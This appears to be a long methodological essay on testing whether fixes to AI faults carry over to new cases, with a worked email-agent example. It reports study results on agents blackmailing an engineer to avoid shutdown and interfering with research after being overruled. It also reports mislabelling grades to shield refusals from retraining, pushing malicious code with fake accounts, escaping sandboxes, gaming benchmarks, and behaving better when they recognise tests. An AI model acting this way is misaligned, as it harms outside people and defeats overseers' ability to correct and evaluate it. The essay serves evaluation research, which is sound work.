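Passing some tests is stronger evidence for the fix than passing others, but a clear failure on any of them shows that the fix is too narrow. If the new prompt had failed on rephrased orders, the developer would already have known this. It therefore makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work and stop at the first clear failure. Real use comes last because it is what the company cares about, but failures there are hard to count, since planted orders are rare and unlabeled.

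### Reworded cases

A language model can reword a whole test in minutes. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether rewording helps once a model has trained on the original questions. The researchers took ten models that showed no sign of having seen five benchmarks, trained them on the benchmark questions, and tested them on updated versions. The 20 ways of updating the questions included using synonyms, adding spelling errors, translating into Chinese and writing new questions based on the old ones.

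They scored each way of updating on two measures:

fidelity = 1 − share of questions whose result changes when somebody updates the question

contamination resistance = 1 − share of updated questions whose result changes when the model trains on the originals

For example, training on 100 original questions might turn 22 of the updated ones from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong, which gives a resistance of 0.76. Low fidelity means the update changed what the questions measure, perhaps by making them harder.

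None of the 20 methods was significantly more resistant than leaving the questions unchanged across all five benchmarks, and none combined high fidelity with high resistance, though some may still help on a particular benchmark. The models in this experiment had trained on the test questions themselves, which is more direct than most fixes. But training a model on close copies of the failed cases is similar, and the model will probably then pass reworded cases whether or not the fault is gone.

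### New cases of the same kind

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents revised their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model. The researchers split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for making revisions, 10 for choosing among them and 34 held-out tasks. On the held-out tasks, the average success rate of three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4. When the same tasks were used for both revising and scoring, the average rose from 67.6% to 69.7%.

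Wang and colleagues conclude that the revisions were severely overfitted to the tasks used to make them, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The gain on the reused tasks was only 2.1 points, and with two runs of 34 tasks, a change of 1.4 points is about one attempt out of 68. The experiment showed no useful improvement on new tasks, but it could not have distinguished a two-point gain from no gain.

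*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA, the prompt-improving program from Hu and Tang's experiments, produced strong gains on one set of tasks but weak or negative transfer to a later set.

Other fixes do carry over to new cases. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a program chose prompts for a research agent by their results on 24 tasks. On 500 test tasks covering 254 topics, none of which had come up during tuning, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain on the 24 tasks had been larger, probably because choosing the highest-scoring prompt on a small, noisy sample tends to overstate its gain. However, the same automatic grader scored both sets of tasks, so some of the gain could come from prompts that suit this grader. Only scoring by a different grader or human readers could rule that out.

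A system can also get better at a type of test without having been trained on any of the test's own questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and about 19 points higher on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks. The gap shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

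Leaked answers probably do not explain the newer models' lead. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models led only when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. They had no lead in the usual format, in which the model does not see the list of possible answers. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice questions.

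Training on tasks like those in a test can distort a check after a fix, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard it as cheating. A coding agent trained on repairs in the test's format may get better at handling the format more than at repairing code. The developer can make the comparison with the fixed version fairer by first training the old version on unrelated tasks in the same format.

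### Anthropic's attempts to train away blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which AI agents faced fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

The full report of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training meant to remove the fault. It measured the average rate of misconduct in three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Most of these comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the model couldn't have read about it.

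| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misconduct in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Situations like the test, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

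Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes. The report's introduction gives the last result as zero, but later comparisons in the report imply about 1%.

For the training that resembled the test, Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The team first kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI refused to act unethically. Training on these reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the test.

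The team then changed how it produced the answers. It added instructions to the system prompt, for instance to work openly and respect established rules, and deleted them before training. The AI still resisted the temptation, but its answers more often explained why. Training on these answers lowered misconduct to about 3%. The explanations appeared in the visible answers because the model's hidden reasoning was switched off.

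The advice examples are much less like the test. In each one, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the AI what to do. The AI has no goal of its own at stake and takes no action. This "difficult advice" set had 28 times less text than the largest set of test-like situations but the same effect.

Training on advice that differed from the test cases was not enough by itself, though. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

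Anthropic also has a broader automated alignment assessment, which tests for many kinds of misconduct and was not used to write the training examples. Training on situations like the test did not improve results on this assessment. The model trained on difficult advice did better on an older version of it, and had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour among the models compared, including those trained on the small and large sets of test-like situations.

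Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the test-like situations. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

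Material even further from the test also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures can't be compared with the 22% and 3% above, because they cover only blackmail and come from a different starting model. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

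The honeypot scores probably overstate slightly how well the winning training sets work, because the team compared many sets by those scores. The broader assessment is better evidence, provided that nobody used it to choose the set. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their evaluations can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

### How a narrow fix weakens the test

Kutasov and colleagues say that training on test-like situations is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general.

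Suppose half of all candidate models have a broad fault. The test catches 90% of these, and models without the fault always pass. A model that passes then has the fault with a probability of:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%

Now suppose the developer trains every model on near-copies of the test. The fault remains, but the test catches only 5% of the faulty models:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) = 49%

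The probability was 50% before the test, so a pass now provides almost no information. The company has failed to remove the fault and has also lost its way of detecting it, and it may not notice either problem.

This matters less for a narrow fault. If a model is vulnerable to one jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets round its safety training), Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on that jailbreak. The test then covers nearly all the cases where the fault occurs.

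### When optimising for tests does carry over

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes fixes that reached further. AI agents invented and tested training methods to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying planted instructions. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The agents could see their scores but none of the test examples, and a monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data.

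For all ten faults, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on another benchmark hidden from the agents. The fixes also helped in almost all the open-ended audits, in which another AI improvises a multi-turn conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the result did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark.

The scoring rule made narrow fixes unattractive. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

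closed = (new score − old score) / (best possible score − old score)

They then combined the benchmark results with the geometric mean, which multiplies k values and takes the k-th root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

A method can beat the untrained model on an unknown benchmark while leaving most of the fault in place. Still, the experiment suggests that optimising for tests is less dangerous when the tests differ from each other and the training data is not allowed to imitate them.

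It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's fix for blackmail reaches other kinds of misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures after Anthropic's models had largely stopped blackmailing in the old tests. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment, but its team decides to go ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in 5, though both told the team what they had done.

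In another scenario, Claude models graded transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction for ethical reasons. The correct label was "non-compliant", but according to the prompt, this label would be used to train such refusals away. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the prompt instead said that the correct label would strengthen the refusals, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 3.3% of attempts.

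These results show that misconduct remained in new situations, but they don't show that the earlier fix had no effect there. Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that produce failures, and adapted them to some of the models. The oldest Claude model they list is Opus 4.5, which already had the improved training. Running an older model such as Opus 4 on the same scenarios would show whether misconduct used to be more common.

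### Faults that return in certain contexts

Even a new set of questions can miss a fault that appears only in a certain context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to praise dictators or give dangerous advice.

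One proposed remedy is to dilute the bad training data with good data. Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to programming. They asked the questions both in the normal way and with a system prompt that told the model to answer in a Python template, which resembles the code in the training data.

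| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, Python template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Someone who used only the normal questions would have concluded that dilution had almost completely solved the problem, even with 90% insecure code.

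The context that triggers misaligned answers doesn't have to look technical. In a related experiment, the only harmful examples in the training data were recipes with fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests that mentioned boredom on a fishing trip, and to none that mentioned boredom on a road trip.

Corrective training after the fault has appeared is closer to what most developers do. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the normal questions. With the Python template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned (roughly ten in 2,400), about ten times the rate without the template. Most of these came from two of the eight questions. The original model, which had none of this training, gave no misaligned answers.

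The researchers do not dismiss such remedies, which often eliminate misconduct in ordinary contexts and reduce it in the contexts that trigger it. But a developer may mistake a clean result on standard questions for proof that the fault is gone. A developer who knows where the fault came from should therefore include test cases that resemble that source. If training examples styled as IT support tickets taught the email agent to obey attachments, some of the held-out mailboxes should contain support tickets.

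### Damage to neighbouring cases

A fix can also reach too far, as when the email agent stops reading invoices that its user asked it to pay.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured this kind of damage for repairs to jailbreaks. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given a harmful answer. Around each case, they generated 29 neighbouring prompts:

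- 19 harmful ones with the same meaning, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings
- 5 harmless ones with the same structure
- 5 harmless ones with the same key words

A good fix makes the model refuse the original prompt and similar harmful prompts, but not similar harmless ones. The benchmark reports the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts separately, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

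The researchers tested four repairs that push a model's internal state towards refusal while it runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Repair | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours accepted | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.28% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.78% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.47% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.09% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.21% |

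With CAST, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points, but acceptance of harmless requests that resemble the repaired failure fell by 26.3 points. About one in four of these requests is newly refused. A developer who checked for side effects with MMLU alone would have missed this, because general tests contain few such requests. If they make up 1% of all requests, the overall acceptance rate falls by about 0.26 points, too little for almost any test to detect.

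A fix can also harm general performance more than it affects neighbouring cases. On Mistral-7B, AlphaSteer reduced the acceptance of harmless neighbouring requests by only 3.4 points but lowered the MMLU score by 10.3 points. Developers therefore need to test both neighbouring cases and general performance.

In the row without a repair, the model refused 31.2% of the original prompts and their harmful neighbours, even though the researchers had chosen the original prompts because the model answered them. A small change of wording often made the failure disappear, so evaluators also need to run the old model on the neighbours.

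The harmful neighbours are reworded cases, so a high score on them doesn't show that the repair works on different requests with the same aim. "Accepted" means only that the model did not refuse, so its answer could still be poor. The automatic grader agreed with human judges on 92.6% of 202 responses.

Canesse and colleagues' design is easy to adapt to the email agent. A harmless neighbour with the same structure could be an attachment in which a supplier asks for confirmation of a delivery date, after the user has told the agent to answer suppliers. One with the same key words could be a genuine request from the user to forward the payroll file to the accountant.

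### Building a held-out set

Held-out tasks should differ from the development tasks in the same ways that real cases will. If 100 mailboxes use ten wordings for the planted instruction, a random split will put most wordings in both sets, and a fix that works only on those wordings will pass. The developer should instead hold out whole groups: some of the wordings, kinds of document and places where instructions can appear. Each group also needs similar cases that are harmless.

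The people and programs that work on the fix must not have access to the held-out tasks. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to keep their agents from accessing the held-out data, and did not mention the held-out benchmark in the agents' instructions. Such precautions are necessary, since their monitoring flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 submitted methods for cheating, including ten whose training data imitated a benchmark and 26 that resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

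A held-out set also stops being held out once someone uses it to make a choice. For each fault, Chen and colleagues used scores on the held-out benchmark to pick one method for further testing. They therefore treated that benchmark as part of the selection and used the open-ended audits, which they had not used to select anything, as the final test.

### Rationing held-out tasks over repeated evaluations

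Developers learn something about a held-out set from every result on it. After enough rounds of testing, they can fit the fix to the set without seeing any of its tasks. This can happen faster when each result reveals more.

Suppose a developer wants every measured pass rate to be within 5 points of the true one, with 95% confidence for all of them together. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives a sufficient number of tasks:

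n = ln(40 × M) / (2 × 0.05²)

M is the number of different versions the developer could have ended up testing. For a single version, M is 1 and n is 738. If the developer tests ten versions in a row and learns only "pass" or "fail" each time, each result can lead to either of two next versions, so M is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023, and n is 2,124. If the developer instead learns each score as a whole percentage, each round has 101 possible results, M has 19 digits, and n is about 9,050.

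*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that improve themselves. Its method shows the agent only whether a change was accepted and divides the permitted risk of error among all possible histories of decisions. An older method, the Ladder, releases a new score only when it is significantly better than the previous best.

These formulas describe the worst case, and reusing a test set has often done less harm in practice. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that developers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to differences between the old and new images. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) points out that improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones.

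A developer fixing a fault shouldn't rely too much on this. The image tests mostly returned a single score, while evaluations of AI agents often return scores for many criteria. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the number of tasks needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, so good experience with single scores may not apply to these evaluations. A developer who reads the transcripts of failed tasks learns far more than the scores reveal, and should no longer use those tasks to check whether the fix reaches new cases.

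The size of the fix matters too. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* describes a proposal to estimate overfitting from the amount of information needed to describe a model to an informed outsider. By this standard, a one-sentence prompt can hold very little about 100 particular mailboxes, while training on millions of tokens can store a great deal. But a short fix can still be narrow, like the sentence about attachments.

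Suppose the email company writes 600 tasks in 12 groups of 50, each with its own type of document and style of order. It could use them like this:

| Groups | Use | What the developers see |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Finding faults and designing fixes | Everything |
| 2 | Choosing between fixes | Pass or fail for each fix |
| 6 | Final checks, two groups at a time | Nothing until the check is over |

At each final check, the company opens two sealed groups of tasks and runs the old and new versions on both. If the fix fails, the developers will want to read the transcripts, so the two groups join the open tasks. The next attempt needs two new sealed groups, because the developers will have designed it with those failures in mind.

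The sealed tasks are enough for three checks, but dividing them makes each check less precise. If a fifth of the tasks change result between versions, the standard error of the gain is about 4.5 points with 100 tasks, compared with 2.6 with all 300. Two groups are also a small sample of the situations that an email agent can meet. The company should therefore keep writing new groups, preferably with authors who don't know how the latest fix works.

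## When the system can tell that it is being tested

Held-out tasks show how broadly a fix works only if the system treats them like real work. Language models sometimes infer from an artificial situation that they are being tested, and then behave more carefully than usual. If a newer version recognises more tests, a drop in its failure rate may come from that, from better behaviour overall, or from both.

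Running the old and new versions on the same tasks doesn't separate these explanations, because one version may recognise more of the tasks as tests. The fix itself can cause this difference, since training a model on situations like the test may also teach it to recognise tests.

### How recognition changes the failure rate

The failure rate in an evaluation is a mixture of two rates:

observed rate = share recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised

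Suppose a new version of the email agent recognises tests more often than the old one but otherwise behaves the same:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests recognised | 20% | 90% |
| Failure rate when it recognises the test | 2% | 2% |
| Failure rate when it does not | 30% | 30% |
| Observed failure rate | 24.4% | 4.8% |

The observed rate falls by 19.6 points, but the agent handles real mail as it did before. It will still obey about 30% of the orders planted there, unless it mistakes the mail for a test.

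Recognition can also hide a real improvement. If the fix had also halved the failure rate in unrecognised tests, from 30% to 15%, the new version's observed rate would be 3.3% instead of 4.8%. With unpaired samples and a 5% significance level, distinguishing those two rates 80% of the time takes about 2,700 runs at each rate. If the agent never recognised a test, the developer would only have to distinguish 15% from 30%, which takes about 120 runs at each rate.

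Test runs without a failure are also weaker evidence when the agent can recognise tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, 300 runs without a failure include only about 30 where it was unaware of being tested. By the rule of three, the developer can then conclude that the failure rate in unrecognised tests is below about 10%, rather than 1%.

### The replay of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested AI agents on challenges that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

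*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how AISI replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. During long tasks, the software replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, so the researchers could change the information a model had by editing the summary. They added up to 16 clarifications to it, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

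Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued. After reading the transcripts, the researchers thought part of this improvement might come from Opus 5.5 more often suspecting that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model respects its limits. Models that suspected this generally did not attack.

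AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was more general. In each, an agent had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Claude model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
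| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs hit the model's context limit before reaching the planned number of turns.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, much less often than the later Claude models. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it named alignment in 45% of its answers, again less often than the later models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the later models' lower attack rates to better alignment.

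Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs in the original evaluation. Those runs had internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Both organisations found that newer models took such actions far less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed.

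The two positions are compatible, since better training and better recognition could both have lowered the rate. The models' stated reasons for stopping give Anthropic's view some support. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. But a model that suspects a test may give the same reasons, so they don't settle the question.

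### How much recognition would explain the fall

The mixture formula shows how often a newer model would have to recognise the test for recognition alone to explain its lower rate. Suppose Mythos 5 practically never recognised the test, and a newer model behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise it but never attacks when it does. Then:

share recognised = 1 − new rate / old rate

This gives required shares of about 98% for Opus 5 and 99.5% for Mythos 5.1. Allowing for chance lowers these figures by only two or three percentage points. If the newer models sometimes attacked in tests they recognised, the required shares would be higher.

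So recognition would have to be almost universal if it is equally common in all kinds of runs, which it may not be. If a newer model recognised the test in exactly the runs where it would otherwise have attacked, it would need to recognise it in only about 60% of all runs. This is an extreme case, but a conspicuous chance to break the rules can itself look like a test, so recognition may well be more common in the runs where the model would otherwise be most likely to attack.

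### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

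Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. But the model's outputs expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Under the same assumptions, recognition alone could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% if Mythos 5.2 recognised 92% of the scenarios as tests. Recognising about 36% would be enough if those were all scenarios it would otherwise have failed. Two published figures give an idea of how often it recognises tests, though neither comes from the sandbox tests.

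In Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, an investigator used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge scored how strongly the readings linked awareness of a test to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a higher figure, 96%, for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, but it counts cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is weaker than acting on that possibility.

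If recognition was evenly spread and close to 43%, a system whose behavior had not changed would still have failed in at least 22% of scenarios, so most of the fall would be a real improvement. If recognition was close to 96%, there may have been no improvement. The improvement is probably partly real, but we can't tell from these figures how large it is.

### Whether recognition changes conduct

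If a model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, the two rates in the mixture are equal and the share of tests it recognises no longer matters. Anthropic asks for this consistency in Claude's constitution. But as cheema points out, Anthropic publishes little or no estimate of how awareness of tests changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction. The 43% figure shows that awareness often affected a choice, but not whether it made the choice better or worse.

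A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated can also fail more often, because it may conclude that nobody can get hurt. In AISI's 100 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, yet it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might have attacked less often if it had believed that its targets were real. If so, a newer version could fail more often because it recognised more simulations, even if it would behave no worse in real use.

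Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take such failures seriously. A model can still cause harm when it believes that nothing is real. In the July incident, for example, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated.

### Comparing runs with and without suspicion

One way to measure the effect of recognition is to compare failure rates between runs in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested and runs in which it did not. Low rates in both groups are somewhat reassuring, but the comparison is confounded because suspicion is not randomly assigned.

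Suppose suspicion has no effect on an agent, and a test contains two kinds of scenario:

| | 100 artificial-looking scenarios | 100 realistic scenarios | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, with or without suspicion | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Runs with suspicion | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Expected failures in these runs | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Runs without suspicion | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Expected failures in these runs | 1 | 24 | 25 |

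The system fails in 10% of the runs where it suspects it is being tested and in 25% of the others. The rates differ because the scenarios that look artificial, and so raise suspicion, are easier to resist. The gap therefore doesn't show that suspicion prevents more than half of the failures. If those scenarios were harder to resist, suspicion would seem to cause failures.

Comparing only runs of the same scenario removes this problem, but differences can still arise during a run. A longer run gives the model more time both to become suspicious and to fail. The model's conduct can also influence its belief that it is being tested. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of its attack, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another Claude model judged that in 18 of the 25 runs, the evidence gathered during the run pointed against any link between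 the maintainer and the exercise. A statement such as "this is only a test" may therefore be an excuse for an action the model was already pursuing.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's tools for reading internal states indicated that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had unwritten suspicions of a test in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

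Runs in which a system voices no suspicion look too good if they include some in which it silently recognised the test. Suppose the new email agent recognises 90 of 100 tests but says so in only 45. In the other 55 runs, it silently recognises 45 tests and fails 2% of them, and it does not recognise the remaining 10 and fails 30% of those. Its failure rate across all 55 is about 7%. A developer who took this as the rate for unrecognised tests would underestimate it by a factor of four.

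A randomised experiment is better. The developer can run one set of scenarios, add clear signs of a test to a randomly chosen half of the runs, and compare the failure rates. Any systematic difference comes from the added signs. Their effect may still differ from that of suspicion that arises by itself, and the developer will learn little if the model already recognises nearly all the runs as tests without them.

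AISI's replay was an experiment of this kind because the researchers chose at random which clarifications to add. The clarifications changed how Mythos 5 answered direct questions but not how it acted. Once about four were added, most of its answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking. Asking a model whether it recognises a test, or whether an action is wrong, is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does.

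### More realistic tests and real use

More realistic tests reduce the share of runs that a model recognises as tests, so the observed failure rate gets closer to the rate for unrecognised tests. The old version has to attempt them too, as with any new tasks. If the old email agent failed in 29% of realistic mailboxes and the new one in 28%, the earlier fall from 24.4% to 4.8% would have been almost entirely due to the new agent recognising tests more often.

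Realism is hard to achieve, though. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replay because the model so often identified it as a simulation, and the institute is still working on more realistic simulations. Realism can also conflict with safety. The original July evaluation was unusually realistic because the agents had access to the live internet, but that access also let Mythos 5 reach real people. AISI's cyber tests no longer include it by default.

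Records from real use avoid most of this problem because the tasks are real, though a model can still mistake them for tests. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs that a model mistook its situation for a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. That is far below the 89% for GPT-6 Astra in AISI's scenarios, although the tasks were different. If a fixed system fails about as rarely in comparable real work as in the evaluation, recognition of the test is unlikely to explain much of its good score. For dangerous faults, these records have to come from a restricted deployment, in which the system does real work but software blocks the harmful action.

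## Whether the change removed the cause

A developer can show that a change improved a system on new tasks and in real work and still be wrong about why the system failed. The mistake matters because people rely on the diagnosis when they apply the same fix to other systems that seem to have the same fault, and when they remove safeguards that no longer seem necessary.

### From a better score to a cause

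The tempting argument goes like this:

1. The developer concluded that C was causing the failures.
2. The developer made a change aimed at C.
3. The change raised the score.
4. Therefore C was the cause.

The last step wrongly assumes that the change could only have raised the score by removing C. For example, the developer of the email agent added a sentence to the prompt to stop the agent from mistaking text in attachments for orders. The score may instead have risen because the agent started to skim attachments, in which case it would still obey any planted order it happened to read. The developer could detect this by asking the agent questions that only the attachments answer.

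A change can also stop a symptom without removing its cause. If software blocks all mail to unknown addresses, the payroll file stays inside the company, but the agent still tries to send it.

Finally, a change can remove just one of several conditions that are all necessary for the failure. The file leaks only if the agent obeys the planted order, can open the payroll folder and can send mail outside the company, so removing any one of these conditions stops the leaks. If three developers each removed a different condition, each could use the argument above to claim a different cause.

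InfoQ argued this way when it took the success of the Reddit user's script as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis of Claude Code.

An improvement is still some evidence for the diagnosis. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the diagnosis is right / chance of the result if it is wrong)

Suppose the developer thinks the diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right. If the diagnosis is right, the change has a 90% chance of raising the score. If it is wrong, the change still has a 60% chance, because most sensible advice in a prompt helps a little. A higher score then raises the probability of the diagnosis only from 40% to 50%. If a wrong diagnosis had only a 10% chance of producing the same result, the probability would rise to 86%. The developer therefore needs to look for results that would be unlikely under the rival explanations.

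### Predictions that can separate two explanations

Suppose the email developer has a more specific diagnosis. In half of the 100 mailboxes, the software pastes the attachment's text below the user's message with nothing between them, so the agent can't see where the user's words end. In the other half, the agent opens the attachment as a separate file. To fix the problem, the developer has the software add the line "Attachment: treat with caution" above the pasted text and, for comparison, to the separate files.

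A colleague thinks that the missing boundary is irrelevant and that the line simply makes the agent more careful. The two explanations can predict the same total:

| | Failures before the fix | After, if the boundary was the problem | After, if the agent is just more careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mailboxes with pasted text | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| 50 mailboxes with separate files | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| All 100 | 30 | 12 | 12 |

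Before the fix, failures are concentrated where the suspected cause is present. This supports the diagnosis only a little, because the pasted attachments might just contain more persuasive orders. The results after the fix are more informative, provided the agent failed often enough on the separate files before the fix for a drop to be visible. If it had failed in only one of those 50 mailboxes, both explanations would have predicted almost the same result there.

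The developer should write the prediction down before running the fixed version, because anyone who divides the mailboxes in 20 different ways afterwards will probably find a division in which the improvement falls mostly on one side by chance.

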